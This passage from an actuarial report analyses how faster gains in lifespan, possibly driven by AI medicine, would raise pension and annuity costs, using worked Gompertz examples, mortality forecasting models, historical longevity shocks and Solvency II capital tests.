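| 4%, for example with wages | 22.8 | 35.9 | 58% | None |

When a pension grows at the same rate as the discount rate, a payment due at 100 costs as much today as one due at 66, provided the pensioner is alive to collect it. The annuity factor, which is the cost today of each dollar of starting annual pension, then equals remaining life expectancy, so a 50% rise in remaining life expectancy raises the cost by 50%. If the pension grows faster than the discount rate, each added year costs more than the one before, and the total cost has no upper limit as lives lengthen. Pensions linked to prices or wages and valued at low interest rates are therefore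 the most exposed to a breakthrough in lifespan.

British schemes lie in between. The Pension Protection Fund notes that its compensation includes no yearly increases on pensions earned before April 1997 and capped increases on those earned later. On that basis, liabilities are more than four times as sensitive to ordinary bond yields as to yields after inflation. Linking the older pensions to prices, up to a cap of 2.5% a year, could raise liabilities by just under 12%, about twice the rise the Fund expects if members live two years longer.

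### A one-off fall or a faster trend

Death rates can turn out lower than forecast in two ways. They can drop once and then resume falling at the old rate, as they might after a single new treatment that everyone takes. Or they can fall faster every year than forecast, as they might if AI permanently increased the pace of medical discovery.

At 65, a one-off fall of 30% in every death rate raises the cost of the example pension by 10%, exactly as much as the fast-gain trend of 3% a year. At other ages the two effects differ sharply. The 45-year-old in the table has a pension that starts at 65, while the other two people are already drawing theirs.

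| Age now | Added cost, one-off fall of 30% | Added cost, 3% a year instead of 0.74% |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 13% | 28% |
| 65 | 10% | 10% |
| 85 | 21% | 8% |

An immediate cut in death rates adds a large percentage to the cost of an 85-year-old's pension, because death rates at that age are already high and the pension has few years left to run. A faster trend of improvement adds less because most of its effect comes too late for people that age. For a 45-year-old, the faster trend adds more than the immediate cut, because twenty years of faster improvement build up before the pension starts and the improvement continues throughout retirement.

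US actuaries find the same pattern with real tables. In a sensitivity test, the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's *Mortality Improvement Model, MIM-2021-v4* (2023) raises the assumed long-term rate of mortality improvement by one percentage point. Life expectancy rises by about 1.7 years at age 45, 0.6 at 65 and 0.25 at 75. The model moves to the long-term rate gradually, which delays the benefit further. For a 75-year-old, raising the short-term rate by half a point adds as much to life expectancy as raising the long-term rate by a full point.

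The main longevity risk for a scheme made up mostly of pensioners is a sudden drop in death rates, while for a scheme with many younger members it is a lasting change in the trend. A test that uses only one kind of shock can miss most of a scheme's exposure. For example, the standard longevity stress for European insurers is a one-off fall in death rates.

### Why the liability jumps at once

A pension fund's recorded liability includes the present value of payments due in forty years, so it changes on the day the fund's actuary adopts a new lifespan forecast.

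A fund with 1,000 members aged 65, each with a pension of 20,000 a year, would record a liability of 288 million on the current forecast. If its actuary switched to the fast-gain forecast, the liability would immediately rise to 318 million. Yet the fund would pay only about 1 million more in the first ten years and about 11 million more in the first twenty. Over the members' whole lives, the extra payments would come to 67 million, with five-sixths of that due after they turn 85. A twenty-year budget projection, such as the one by Harris and colleagues, therefore misses most of what faster gains in lifespan would cost for people now aged 65.

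The contrast is greater when the delay is longer. For a 45-year-old, the same change of forecast adds 28% to the recorded cost of a pension that will not start for another twenty years.

Longer expected lives raised the liabilities of Dutch pension funds twice within a few years. New rules first required the funds to account for future improvements in death rates as well as current rates, which added 5–6%, according to Oppers and colleagues. An updated forecast in 2010 then added another 7%, or €50 billion. The funds could not raise enough in contributions to cover the increase, and the country began to discuss cutting pensions.

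A fund that keeps using an old life expectancy forecast owes just as much as one that updates it, but finds out later. In 2003, two-thirds of the large US schemes that Oppers and colleagues examined still used a life table from 1983. When a 2007 table became compulsory, schemes still using the 1983 table had to add 2.1 years to men's life expectancy at 63.

Smaller revisions are routine. British schemes mostly use a projection model that the actuarial profession's Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI) updates each year. The last two updates together added three to four months to life expectancy at 65, according to the consultancy LCP's *Are life expectancies bouncing back?* (2026). By the rule of thumb, that raises liabilities by about 1%. LCP thinks the next version, due in March 2027, could add more. However, it considers the model too optimistic about the near future at older ages and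 advises many schemes to assume less.

Falling interest rates can also raise liabilities overnight, but schemes have some protection against that. The Pension Protection Fund estimates that a 0.1 percentage point fall in government bond yields raises both the liabilities and the assets of British schemes by 1.2%. Two extra years of life raise liabilities as much as a half-point fall in yields. But ordinary shares and bonds do not gain value when pensioners live longer, so unless a scheme has bought insurance or a longevity swap, the whole increase reduces its surplus or adds to its deficit.

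### The rule of thumb in practice

Most published estimates of the cost of an added year of life fall between 2% and 4%, whether they come from models or from schemes' own accounts.

| Source | Estimate | Cost per added year |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz example at 3% | 1 to 10 years add 3.6% to 32% | 3.1–3.6% |
| Oppers and colleagues, US schemes | 3 years add 9% | 3% |
| Pension Protection Fund, UK schemes | 2 years add 5.9% | 3% |
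| Canadian tables of 2026 | 1 year adds 2–3% | 2–3% |

The US estimate is the most useful check because it comes from what schemes reported. Oppers and colleagues used filings from 1995 to 2007, which show the life table each scheme used and when it changed to a newer one. They separated the effect of the new table on liabilities from the effects of discount rates, benefit payments and membership. BIS's *Longevity Risk Transfer Markets* puts the cost at 3–4%, citing the same IMF study, and PwC (2025) tells companies with a £500 million scheme to expect to pay about £15 million, or 3%, for each added year of life.

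The British figure is slightly too low. The Pension Protection Fund approximates two extra years of life by treating each member as two years younger. But a 63-year-old can expect to live only about 1.6 years longer than a 65-year-old, because some people die in between. The same substitution in the Gompertz example adds 5.8% to the cost, almost the same as the Fund's 5.9%. Each added year of life therefore raises the cost by closer to 3.6%.

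The most recent evidence comes from Canada, where the Canadian Institute of Actuaries published its first new life tables for pensioners in over a decade in March 2026, in *2024 Canadian Pensioner Mortality Research Project* (Kaufhold, Ismail and Ramonat, 2026). The tables draw on about 330,000 deaths and, according to Benefits Canada, the records of 48 pension plans. Actuaries can combine them with a scale of future improvements that the Institute issued in 2024. Normandin Beaudry, a Canadian consultancy, estimates in a bulletin also titled *2024 Canadian Pensioner Mortality Research Project* that the tables and the scale together add about one year to life expectancy at 65 and 2–3% to liabilities.

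Most of that comes from the new improvement scale, which assumes a faster decline in death rates. According to TELUS Health's *New Canadian Mortality Assumptions*, the new scale assumes that death rates between 40 and 90 will eventually fall by 1.3% a year, up from 0.8% in the old one. In the Gompertz example, a year of life gained through a faster decline adds about 3% to the cost of a pension at a 3% discount rate and a little over 2% at 5%, because the added payments come late. Both figures are consistent with TELUS Health's estimate that annuity factors rise by 2–4%, depending on age and sex.

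The Institute told Insurance Portal (*New mortality tables released*) that the new tables would raise liabilities "particularly for older plan members", but a faster trend should mainly affect younger members. The most likely explanation is that the tables and the scale affect different ages. The tables correct today's death rates, which has the same effect as a one-off fall in those rates.

Canadian plans can also place two different values on the same pensions. Valuations that assume the plan will continue should already take the new tables into account, while those that assume it will close must use the 2014 tables until the standards change. In May 2026 the Actuarial Standards Board's *Initial Communication of a Promulgation of the Mortality Table* (2026) proposed using the new tables and scale from 1 February 2027 to calculate the lump sums that members can take instead of a pension.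 Members who take a lump sum after that date would probably receive more for the same pension than those who took one a month earlier.

No scheme has ever had to absorb ten added years of life expectancy, so the rule is untested at that scale. Woolner, in *An end to the beginning*, applied it at 3% for each added year and concluded that life expectancy would have to jump by ten years within twelve months to damage schemes' funding nearly as much as the 2008 crash did. He thought that far less likely than another crash. His implied 30% increase in cost is close to the 32% in the worked example only because the example uses a level pension and a 3% discount rate. The same ten years would add 43% to the cost of a pension linked to prices, and more than 50% to the cost of one that rises faster than the discount rate.

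## How mortality is forecast, and how far past forecasts missed

Actuaries forecast death rates mainly by extending past trends. Most such forecasts made before 2011 underestimated life expectancy, often by about three years over two decades. In Britain, many later forecasts overestimated it. The methods work fairly well because death rates usually change slowly. They make almost no allowance for a medical breakthrough, and a forecaster relying on them would need years of data to recognise one.

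### Extending the trend

Most forecasters work only from past death rates because, as Oppers and colleagues point out, starting from the causes of death requires a forecast for each cause and a model of how it affects death rates. Forecasters would have to predict, for example, how many people will smoke, develop cancer or survive a heart attack.

The demographers Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published the best-known method of this kind in 1992:

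$$\ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)\,k(t) + \varepsilon(x,t)$$

Here *m(x,t)* is the death rate at age *x* in year *t*, and *a(x)* is the average logarithm of the death rate at that age. The index *k(t)* measures overall mortality and falls as people live longer. The factor *b(x)* is how strongly the death rate at age *x* responds to the index, and the last term is the variation the model doesn't explain. The model accounted for 93% of the variation in US death rates and became the standard in the research literature.

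To forecast, the actuary only has to project the index. The usual assumption is that it changes by the same amount each year, plus a random disturbance:

$$k(t) = k(t-1) + d + e(t)$$

The best estimate of the yearly change *d* is the total change in the index over the period studied, divided by the number of years.

Suppose death rates after 65 fall by 0.74% in an average year, and the yearly figure typically varies by 2 percentage points in either direction (one standard deviation). Over ten years, good and bad years partly cancel out, so the typical deviation from the forecast is 2% times the square root of ten, or about 6.3%. The table shows the probability, under the model, of the fall in death rates in each of the three scenarios happening within a decade.

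| Scenario | Death rates after ten years, compared with forecast | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow gain | 12% lower | About 1 in 50 |
| Fast gain | 21% lower | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Breakthrough | 69% lower | Less than 1 in 10⁷⁵ |

The last figure can't be taken literally because it assumes that the average improvement never changes and that yearly deviations from it follow a bell curve. If the actuary also allows for error in an average estimated from fifty years of data, the fast-gain probability rises to about 1 in 2,000, but the calculated probability of the breakthrough remains practically zero.

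The model is also slow to reflect a new trend. Suppose an actuary refits it every year to the latest forty years of data, and improvement suddenly rises from 0.74% a year to 3%. After five years, the fitted average is only 1.0%. After ten, it is 1.3%, so the forecast reflects about a quarter of the change. A shorter fitting period would respond faster but add noise. A five-year average has a margin of error of nearly 2 percentage points either way, so it could not reliably distinguish the old trend from one more than twice as fast.

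The model also fixes how strongly death rates at each age respond to the index, which would be a problem if a drug slowed ageing. If death rates at 90 began to fall faster than those at 70, after decades of falling more slowly, the model would keep projecting the old pattern. It has already been hard to fit to British data, because people born in certain years have had unusually large improvements in mortality throughout their lives.

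### The British model and its assumed long-term rate

The CMI's projection model, the usual choice in Britain, starts from the rate at which mortality is now improving and moves gradually to a long-term rate that the user chooses. According to the CMI's guide to the 2025 version, the model estimates the current rate of improvement at each age, separately for men and women, from smoothed death rates in England and Wales for 1985 to 2025.

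The CMI illustrates its results with 1.5% a year because many users choose that rate, but it does not recommend one. An actuary who expects AI to speed up medicine can enter a higher number. Since the 2018 version, users have also been able to raise the starting rates to suit their own members. Past data are little help with either choice, so two competent actuaries can use the same model and reach different life expectancies.

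The starting rates follow recent data, so the model responds to a change sooner than a forty-year average would. The drawback for pension schemes is that the forecasts are revised often.

National data can also be a poor guide to how long a scheme's members will live. Between 2001 and 2020, death rates at ages 65 to 89 fell about 1.5 percentage points a year faster in the less deprived areas of England and Wales than in the more deprived ones. Pension scheme members tend to live in less deprived areas. If new treatments reached richer patients first, pension costs could rise well before national death rates fell much.

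### Adding sudden jumps

Some researchers have added shocks to the Lee-Carter model. Robben and Antonio (2023), in *Catastrophe risk in a stochastic multi-population mortality model*, review several versions. The simplest adds a term to the equation for the index:

$$k(t) = k(t-1) + d + e(t) + N(t)\,J(t)$$

*N(t)* is 0 in most years. In a shock year it is 1, and the index jumps by a random amount *J(t)*. A 2006 model by Cox and colleagues made these jumps permanent. In 2009, Chen and Cox argued that most real shocks are temporary and built a version in which a jump affects death rates for only one year.

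Other researchers use a separate probability distribution for extreme changes, which allows for large falls in death rates as well as large rises. Robben and Antonio use a model that switches between calm and turbulent periods. They also let the age pattern differ between shocks, because wars mostly kill the young, while COVID-19 mostly killed the old.

All of these models need data on past shocks, and those data are nearly all about disasters. Robben and Antonio study 14 European countries from 1850 to 2021. The main shocks they identify are wars and epidemics, including cholera, the Spanish flu and COVID-19. In each case deaths rose suddenly and then returned to the declining trend. A breakthrough against ageing would instead make deaths fall and stay down. Robben and Antonio explicitly leave out sudden cures. Cox's permanent jump could represent such a breakthrough, but the actuary would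 have to make up its probability and size.

### What actuaries propose for AI

Several actuaries have suggested sensible ways to choose those numbers in the Society of Actuaries' *The Potential Impact of AI on Human Longevity* (2025), which also includes the essays by Woo and Shang. Emily Dave, a longevity actuary, argues for forecasting each factor that drives death rates, such as smoking, obesity and the use of AI-enabled treatments, with expert help, then converting the results into death rates. She would run the model on more than one path for AI, from a useful tool for doctors to a general intelligence that transforms medicine. She accepts that this is subjective, but thinks it could still be more reliable than extending a trend that AI may break.

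The approach requires someone to forecast every driver, the difficulty that made forecasters prefer extrapolation. Its advantage is that other people can see the guesses and dispute them. Suppose experts put the chance of the breakthrough scenario at 5%. Since that scenario adds 32% to the cost of a level pension at a 3% discount rate, it would add 1.6% to the expected cost, about as much as half a year of extra life. A fund's actual extra cost, however, would be either 32% or zero. Dave leaves open whether an actuary should include such an event in the central forecast or only in the capital that an insurer holds against unlikely losses.

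Peik Hong Tan, a valuation actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposes asking medical AI experts which tools are nearly ready for use and how many hospitals have adopted them. She would also track early signs of success, such as fewer late-stage diagnoses where hospitals use AI to read scans, or better results from robot-assisted surgery. These signs could appear years before national death rates change.

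They could also be false alarms. A large British trial of ovarian cancer screening, published in 2021, found fewer late-stage cancers in one of its screened groups but no significant reduction in deaths from the disease. Trials that measure survival would give more reliable evidence, but much later.

Tan also recommends that insurers test how much money they would need if lives lengthened by 5, 10 or 15 years, and if AI spread through medicine in three to five years, in five to ten, or more slowly. She suggests adding a margin to assumed rates of mortality improvement as evidence emerges. The margin has to differ between products, because an insurer that overestimates gains in lifespan will set aside too little for life insurance, which pays out at death, while one that underestimates them will set aside too little for annuities.

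Nii Amoo Decardi-Nelson, another contributor, suggests combining conventional forecasts with machine learning trained on health records and data from wearable devices. That might detect a change sooner, but a model trained on past patients has no example of a treatment that slows ageing.

So far, these methods have little effect from AI to detect. In 2025, Tan saw no clear evidence that AI had lengthened lives. A year later, LCP expected AI's first effects in health care to be operational, such as less time spent booking appointments, and said it was "yet to be seen" whether AI would meaningfully lengthen lives.

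### British government annuities, 1808 to 1828

Governments and insurers have sold lifelong incomes on outdated forecasts for at least two centuries. In 1808, Britain began letting holders of its perpetual bonds exchange them for life annuities, so that part of the national debt would end when the annuitants died. The Treasury priced the annuities with the Northampton table, which Richard Price had compiled in the eighteenth century from deaths in a single English town.

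People lived much longer than the table implied, partly because death rates had fallen. The politician John Charles Herries told Parliament on 25 March 1828, according to Hansard, the record of its debates, that yearly deaths had declined over forty years from one person in 40 to one in 56. That is an improvement of only about 0.8% a year, close to the pace that US forecasts assume today. Another member, Joseph Hume, attributed much of the decline to vaccination and other medical advances.

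The table was also a poor choice from the start. A third speaker, Monck, observed that insurers used it for the opposite purpose, selling life cover. If it overstated deaths, those insurers gained, but a government paying annuities lost money.

Buyers made the losses worse by choosing people likely to live long. The law let an investor buy an annuity that paid out for as long as somebody else lived, and speculators looked for people in unusually good health. According to surviving records analysed in *Adverse Selection in Annuity Markets* (Rothschild 2007), speculators picked 353 men aged 59 to 64 between 1828 and 1850, and 84% of them were still alive in 1854. Prices based on the table were also the same for men and women, although women lived longer, and women made up 70% of the people on whose lives the government sold annuities before 1826.

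In 1819 John Finlaison, who later drew up the replacement tables, warned the Treasury that it was losing money. The same year, a private citizen named Moses Wing sent the government calculations showing losses of 8% to 24% on some annuities. According to his petition in Hansard, the Chancellor replied that a change was not expedient and that new tables would be very difficult to compute. Lord Goderich, a later Chancellor, defended the delay by saying he had not wanted to go to Parliament with "only piece-meal information". In the same debate, Lord King recalled that an insurance company had refused to compete because matching the government's terms would have ruined it.

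Parliament stopped the sales in 1828, nine years after the first warnings. Its members still disagreed about the cost to taxpayers. On 12 March, Lord Althorp cited a loss of £8,000 a week, according to Hansard. Two weeks later he corrected this to about £8,000 a month.

Sales resumed in 1829 at prices based on Finlaison's tables, which drew on the lives of earlier annuitants and treated men and women separately. The magazine Financial History (2025) considers those tables sound. Yet Rothschild finds that later annuitants lived longer than the tables predicted, because even at the new prices the healthiest people were the most eager to buy and the most likely to be chosen by speculators. An insurer that raised annuity prices after an AI breakthrough might have the same problem if customers knew more than it did about which treatments they were taking.

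### AIDS patients' life insurance, 1996

The fastest longevity shock on record hit the viatical settlement industry, a small American industry in which investors bought life insurance policies from terminally ill people for cash. The investor paid the remaining premiums and collected the full sum when the seller died, so earlier deaths meant higher profits. By the early 1990s, many sellers were people with AIDS, whose life expectancy doctors measured in months.

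The investor's return depended almost entirely on the date of death. The Los Angeles Times (2000) gives the example of someone who pays $10,000 for a $12,000 policy. The return is at least 20% if the patient dies within a year, but it drops to 4% a year if the patient lives another four years.

In July 1996, researchers at a conference in Vancouver reported that combinations of drugs could reduce HIV in the blood to very low or undetectable levels. On 16 July, Dignity Partners, a San Francisco company that bought life insurance policies from terminally ill people, stopped taking new applications from people with HIV or AIDS. The Roanoke Times reported that week that the company's shares had lost 77% of their value since the new drugs came out the previous winter.

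Such policies made up 96% of the company's portfolio by face value. In a proxy statement to shareholders, Dignity Partners (1996) proposed selling the whole portfolio and expected to lose about $10.3 million before tax, roughly a seventh of the policies' face value. It had already agreed to sell 197 policies for $8.7 million, after buying them for $9.4 million. Oppers and colleagues estimate that investors across the industry could have lost 20% or more. Many of them were individuals, including a Californian couple of retirement age who had invested $52,000.

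US AIDS deaths fell by 42% between 1996 and 1997 and by another 20% the following year, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Someone infected with HIV typically survived for about 11 years without treatment, while a 20-year-old receiving treatment could expect to live nearly 50 more years.

The fall in US AIDS deaths had little effect on pension funds because AIDS caused few deaths among pensioners. It had been the leading cause of death among Americans aged roughly 25 to 44, as *U.S. AIDS death rate decreases by nearly half (1999)* notes. US life expectancy at birth rose from 76.1 years in 1996 to 76.5 in 1997, partly because deaths from other causes, including homicide, also fell. The CDC's *AIDS Falls from Top Ten Causes of Death* mentions both the rise in life expectancy and the declines in other causes of death.

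Investors learned about the shock from clinical research, well before it could have appeared in annual death statistics. This timing is the most useful detail for actuaries planning for AI, and it supports Tan's proposal to watch leading indicators. But even investors who responded within days could not cancel policies they had already bought, just as a pension fund could not cancel pensions it had already promised.

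### Too few years of life

Most pension losses from longer lives have built up slowly, and other financial changes have often hidden or magnified them. The best-known example is Equitable Life, a British insurer owned by its policyholders. Until 1988 it sold pension policies that let customers convert their savings into an annuity at a guaranteed rate. By the mid-1990s, lower interest rates and longer lives had pushed annuity rates on the open market below the guaranteed rates.

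The company tried to offset the cost by paying smaller final bonuses to customers who used the guarantee. In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that it could not. The ruling added about £1.5 billion to the company's liabilities, and the company closed to new customers that December. In 2001 it cut the value of its with-profits pension policies by 16%, so policyholders without guarantees helped pay for those with them. Taxpayers later funded £1.5 billion in compensation for poor regulation of the company.

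Falling interest rates probably did more damage than longer lifespans. In the previous section's example, a fall in the discount rate from 5% to 3% raises the cost of a pension by 21%, about as much as six extra years of life would. An insurer that has guaranteed a price decades ahead can survive misjudging either interest rates or lifespans but fail if it misjudges both.

Forecasts for whole countries were also too low. Oppers and colleagues cite research from 2000 showing that twenty-year forecasts for Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States had underestimated life expectancy by an average of three years. British official forecasts were repeatedly too low. Forecasters had usually assumed that improvement would soon slow, but it continued.

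The three-year figure refers to life expectancy at birth. Oppers and colleagues argue that errors were just as large at older ages, citing a rise in Dutch life expectancy at 65 from 14 to 18 years between 1971 and 2010. This is weak evidence, because the forecasting error was four years only if forecasters expected no increase at all.

Oppers and colleagues then estimate the cost of another three-year error. They assume that everyone over 65 receives an income worth 60–80% of average pre-retirement earnings, whoever pays for it, and that the age of 65 stays fixed. Three extra years of life would add 1.5–2.0% of GDP to yearly costs in advanced economies by 2050. The present value of the total extra cost would be about 50% of 2010 GDP in advanced economies and about 25% in emerging economies. The calculation uses an interest rate one percentage point above economic growth, and a wider gap would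 reduce the present value.

In some countries, pension schemes were slow to allow for future gains in lifespan. Around 2012, US schemes typically assumed that a 65-year-old man would live only 0.9 years longer than current population death rates implied, although men's life expectancy at 65 had risen by 2.4 years since 1990. Japanese schemes allowed for only 0.2 extra years, after a rise of 2.7 years. Even these small margins had to cover more than future gains, because people with workplace pensions tend to outlive the general population.

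US pension schemes accounted for more than a decade of gains in lifespan in a single revision. In 2014 the Society of Actuaries published new mortality tables that put life expectancy at 65 about two years higher than its previous tables. It estimated that the change would raise liabilities by 4–8%, which employers had to fund.

British schemes had gone further, and by 2012 they typically allowed for 4.0 more years of life than current death rates implied, close to the 3.9-year rise since 1990. Their forecasts now assumed that past gains would continue, but improvement had already slowed.

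### Too many years of life

Death rates in England and Wales fell by an average of more than 2% a year for most of the period from 2002 to 2011. Over the five-year periods ending between 2015 and 2019, they fell by only about 0.5% a year. Forecasters took several years to conclude that the slowdown was not just a run of bad winters. The CMI began lowering its life expectancies around the 2015 version of its model and cut them again in most later versions. *Latest CMI model reveals clear trend in life expectancy*, by Tichá, reported one of those cuts as proof that the slowdown was "no blip".

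Life expectancy at 65 was about 20 months lower in the 2024 version of the CMI's projection model than in the first version, from 2009 (CMI, 2025). Both forecasts are for people of the same age on the same date, so the difference measures how far forecasters' opinion changed. At a discount rate of 3.6% a year, a 20-month reduction lowers the cost of a pension by about 6%, which is as large as the upward revision in the United States.

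The savings went mostly to whoever had promised the pensions. Employers' deficits shrank, and insurers released money they had set aside for payments they no longer expected to make. Legal & General, one of the largest British annuity providers, reported releases of £332 million in 2017 and £433 million in 2018. LCP's surveys show that insurers and reinsurers cut their assumed life expectancies by about another 3% between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, or about eight months for someone expected to live another 22 years.

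Retirees who had bought annuities at the earlier, higher prices received no refund, and neither did schemes that had paid an insurer to take over their pensions. An actuary who adds a large allowance for AI-driven gains in lifespan now could make today's buyers and contributors overpay in the same way if those gains never arrive.

The pandemic then made the trend very hard to read. Age-adjusted death rates in England and Wales were about 10% above their 2015–2019 average in 2020 and 4% above it in 2021. They were 4% below it in 2024 and 6% below it in 2025. Trends have also diverged by age. In 2025, death rates were 7% below the 2015–2019 average at ages 60 to 79 but 2% above it at ages 20 to 59.

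Forecasters had to decide whether the pandemic years were a guide to future mortality. Starting with the 2020 version of its model, the CMI gave no weight to data for 2020 and 2021, and it later reduced the weight on 2022 and 2023. The 2024 version restored full weight to every year and added a separate term for the pandemic's rise and fall. It also let trends differ more by age. Projected life expectancy at 65 rose by about three months for men and two weeks for women, largely because the new method reflected falling death rates among pensioners more fully.

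The 2025 version kept the same method but added about eight weeks to life expectancy for men and six for women, which the CMI (2026) attributes to low mortality in 2025. *Latest mortality model will lead to longer life expectancies for most schemes* (Caine and Harris, 2026) puts the increase at one to two months for most ages. LCP found that insurers had stopped cutting their own assumptions by the end of 2025.

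It is not yet clear whether the current run of record-low death rates reflects recovery from the pandemic or the start of a faster trend. LCP describes 2026 death rates among people over 65 as broadly consistent with the pre-pandemic trend, which suggests recovery. If AI began to lengthen lives in the next few years, the first sign in national statistics would probably be a similar run of record lows, and forecasters would again have to wait to see whether it lasted.

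### How past shocks compare with a breakthrough

The breakthrough scenario needs death rates to fall by 69% within ten years, or about 11% a year. Past falls have been either much slower or confined to a small group of people.

| Episode or scenario | Fall in death rates | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, forty years to the 1820s | About 0.8% a year | Whole population |
| England and Wales, most of 2002–2011 | Just over 2% a year | Adults of all ages |
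| US AIDS deaths, 1996–1997 | 42% in one year | People with HIV, mostly under 50 |
| Fast-gain scenario | 3% a year | Whole population |
| Breakthrough scenario | About 11% a year for ten years | Whole population |

Only the AIDS drugs worked faster than the breakthrough scenario requires. They had advantages that a drug against ageing would lack. AIDS has a single cause, and a blood test could show within weeks whether a treatment was suppressing the virus. Many patients were close to death and willing to accept severe side effects. The fall in deaths slowed sharply once most people who knew they were infected and could benefit had received the drugs.

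Deaths after 65 have many causes and have fallen gradually as many separate improvements spread, including less smoking and better control of blood pressure and cholesterol. At their fastest, these improvements produced yearly gains about two-thirds as large as those in the fast-gain scenario, and Britain sustained that pace for only about a decade. Stefanos Orfanos writes in the Society of Actuaries collection that past gains have usually come slowly enough for actuaries to adjust their methods.

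The absence of a precedent is weaker evidence against a breakthrough than the Lee-Carter probabilities suggest. Robben and Antonio identify no sudden and lasting fall in death rates among the main shocks in 172 years of European data. If such an event had the same small chance of happening every year, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 1.7% a year, or 16% a decade. These are upper limits, and the most likely value could be close to zero. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays constant, while Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in ten years implies that AI will raise it.

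## What a longevity shock does to annuity insurers and reinsurers

An annuity insurer has to increase its reserve, the money it sets aside for future payments, as soon as it accepts that its customers will live longer. The increase comes out of its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed what it owes. A fall in death rates spread over decades can therefore wipe out an insurer's capital within a year, even though it still has enough cash to pay every annuity for a long time.

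### From a new forecast to a shortfall

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, requires them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Britain kept the same standard after leaving the EU. *A Solvency II-Based Framework for Pricing Structural Longevity Risk* (Bouhouche, Said and Badaoui, 2026) expresses this standard as the loss that an insurer has a 99.5% chance of not exceeding over one year. Longer lives add little to an insurer's payments in a single year, so most of the risk is that new information will change the forecast of how long people will live. *Longevity risk under Solvency II* (Richards, Currie and Ritchie) therefore measures how much one year of new data could add to the value of an insurer's annuities.

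Insurers without their own approved model use a standard stress, which assumes that death rates at every age fall permanently by 20%. In the Gompertz example from the earlier section on costs, that adds 1.8 years to life expectancy at 65 and, at a discount rate of 3%, raises the cost of an annuity by 6.5%.

| Shock | Fall in death rates | Years added at 65 | Added cost of an annuity |
|---|---|---|---|
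| British stress test of 2022 | 7.5% | 0.6 | 2.3% |
| European standard stress | 20% | 1.8 | 6.5% |
| Breakthrough scenario | 69% | 10 | 32% |

Suppose an insurer owes 20,000 a year to each of 1,000 people aged 65, and longevity is its only risk. Its reserve is 288 million. The standard stress would add 19 million to that reserve, so the insurer must hold at least 19 million of capital. Most insurers hold more than required. Britain's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, reports in *Life Insurance Stress Test* (2025) that eleven of the largest British annuity insurers together had 185% of their required capital at the end of 2024. At that ratio, the example insurer has 35 million of capital and total assets of 323 million.

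| | Reserve (millions) | Capital (millions) | Capital as a share of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current forecast | 288 | 35 | 185% |
| Slow gain | 299 | 24 | 131% |
| Standard 20% stress | 307 | 16 | 87% |
| Fast gain | 318 | 5 | 23% |
| Breakthrough | 370 | −47 | Insolvent |

The breakthrough raises the reserve by 28% here instead of 32% because these customers are already 65 when it begins.

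After the standard stress, the insurer can still pay everyone but lacks the capital it needs to face another year, so it would have to raise money or stop paying dividends. The fast gain would probably be less severe in practice than it looks in the table, because forecasters would take years to recognise the new trend. The insurer would increase its reserve in steps and could rebuild its capital between them. It would have less time to do so if everyone recognised a breakthrough at once.

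The example leaves out the capital that real insurers hold against falling property prices, bond defaults and other risks, which they could use to cover longer lives if those losses did not occur at the same time. But it also leaves out younger customers, whom insurers take on in large numbers when they buy out pension schemes. For a 45-year-old whose pension starts at 65, the standard stress adds 8% to the cost, while the fast-gain trend adds 28%.

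Bouhouche and colleagues find, using Belgian data, that an immediate fall in death rates requires much more capital than a change in the trend. Their result depends on the size they chose for each shock and does not show that the standard stress is enough for every insurer. Robben and Antonio explain that Solvency II requires separate capital for a catastrophe, which it defines as a sharp rise in deaths, such as a pandemic. It has no equivalent requirement for a sharp and lasting fall.

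### Whether the loss could exceed all of insurers' capital

Faragher and Coughlan estimate in the IFoA's *Longevity Bulletin* that an extreme shock could cost most annuity insurers more than their entire capital, but they do not show their calculations there. In their scenario, treatment from age 65 adds 11.7 years of life, which would raise the cost of an annuity by about 37% in the Gompertz example.

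*A study of the risk of sudden improvement in longevity (NB CDC)* (Tapper, 2026) reproduces Coughlan's summary of the white paper he and Faragher wrote in July 2026. The summary describes a longevity gain of ten years within a decade, which financial markets recognise "long before it is fully realised". That early recognition matters as much as the size of the gain. The loss would emerge over many years if insurers and investors waited for national death rates to fall, but most of it could appear at once if they acted on trial results, as investors in AIDS patients' life insurance did in 1996.

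Britain's 2022 stress test allows a rough check on the capital estimate. The Prudential Regulation Authority asked 16 insurers to assume a severe fall in financial markets, followed by a 7.5% fall in death rates, representing three to five years in which people live longer than expected. Gerken (2023), in *Insurance Stress Test 2022 feedback*, reports that longer lives reduced the insurers' surplus capital from £18.4 billion to £12.3 billion, after reinsurance. Two insurers ended below their capital requirement.

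In the Gompertz example, a breakthrough costs 12 to 14 times as much as that 7.5% fall. Scaling up the £6.1 billion loss by that multiple gives a loss of £75–87 billion. The same insurers had about £89 billion of capital before the test, calculated from their surplus of £34.2 billion and their capital ratio of 162%.

The scaled figure is probably too high, because part of the £6.1 billion was an increase in required capital and because interest rates at the end of 2021 were unusually low. But it also assumes that every reinsurer pays in full, and without reinsurance the longevity shock would have been more than twice as large. Faragher and Coughlan's estimate is therefore plausible if reinsurers fail to pay. If they do pay, a breakthrough might use up most, but not all, of the industry's capital.

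### Life insurance as an offset

Many annuity insurers and large reinsurers also sell life insurance. When customers live longer, the insurer pays life insurance claims later and may collect premiums for longer, which helps offset the cost of longer annuity payments. Actuaries call this natural hedging. Kiff's *New Financial Instruments for Managing Longevity Risk* describes it as a partial hedge.

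In theory the hedge can be perfect. Suppose one person has both an annuity of 20,000 a year and a fully paid life policy worth 667,000 at death. At 3%, 667,000 earns about 20,000 a year in interest, so the insurer can pay the annuity from the interest and the death benefit from the principal. It therefore needs 667,000 today however long the customer lives.

Hardly anyone with an annuity of that size has that much life cover. Many life policies cover people of working age for a fixed number of years, and few of those people die during the term. If death rates fell by 69%, an insurer would save about 3,900 in expected claims on a policy that pays 100,000 if a 45-year-old dies before 65. The same fall would add 93,000 to the cost of a 65-year-old's annuity of 20,000 a year, so the insurer would need about 24 such policies per annuitant to offset the increase.

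A drug that people start taking at 65 would save nothing on life policies that have expired by then. Faragher and Coughlan's case involves such a drug, yet they suggest that gains on life cover from fewer deaths in middle age might keep reinsurers solvent. Those gains could arise only if younger people also took the drug or benefited from other advances at the same time.

### Reinsurance and longevity swaps

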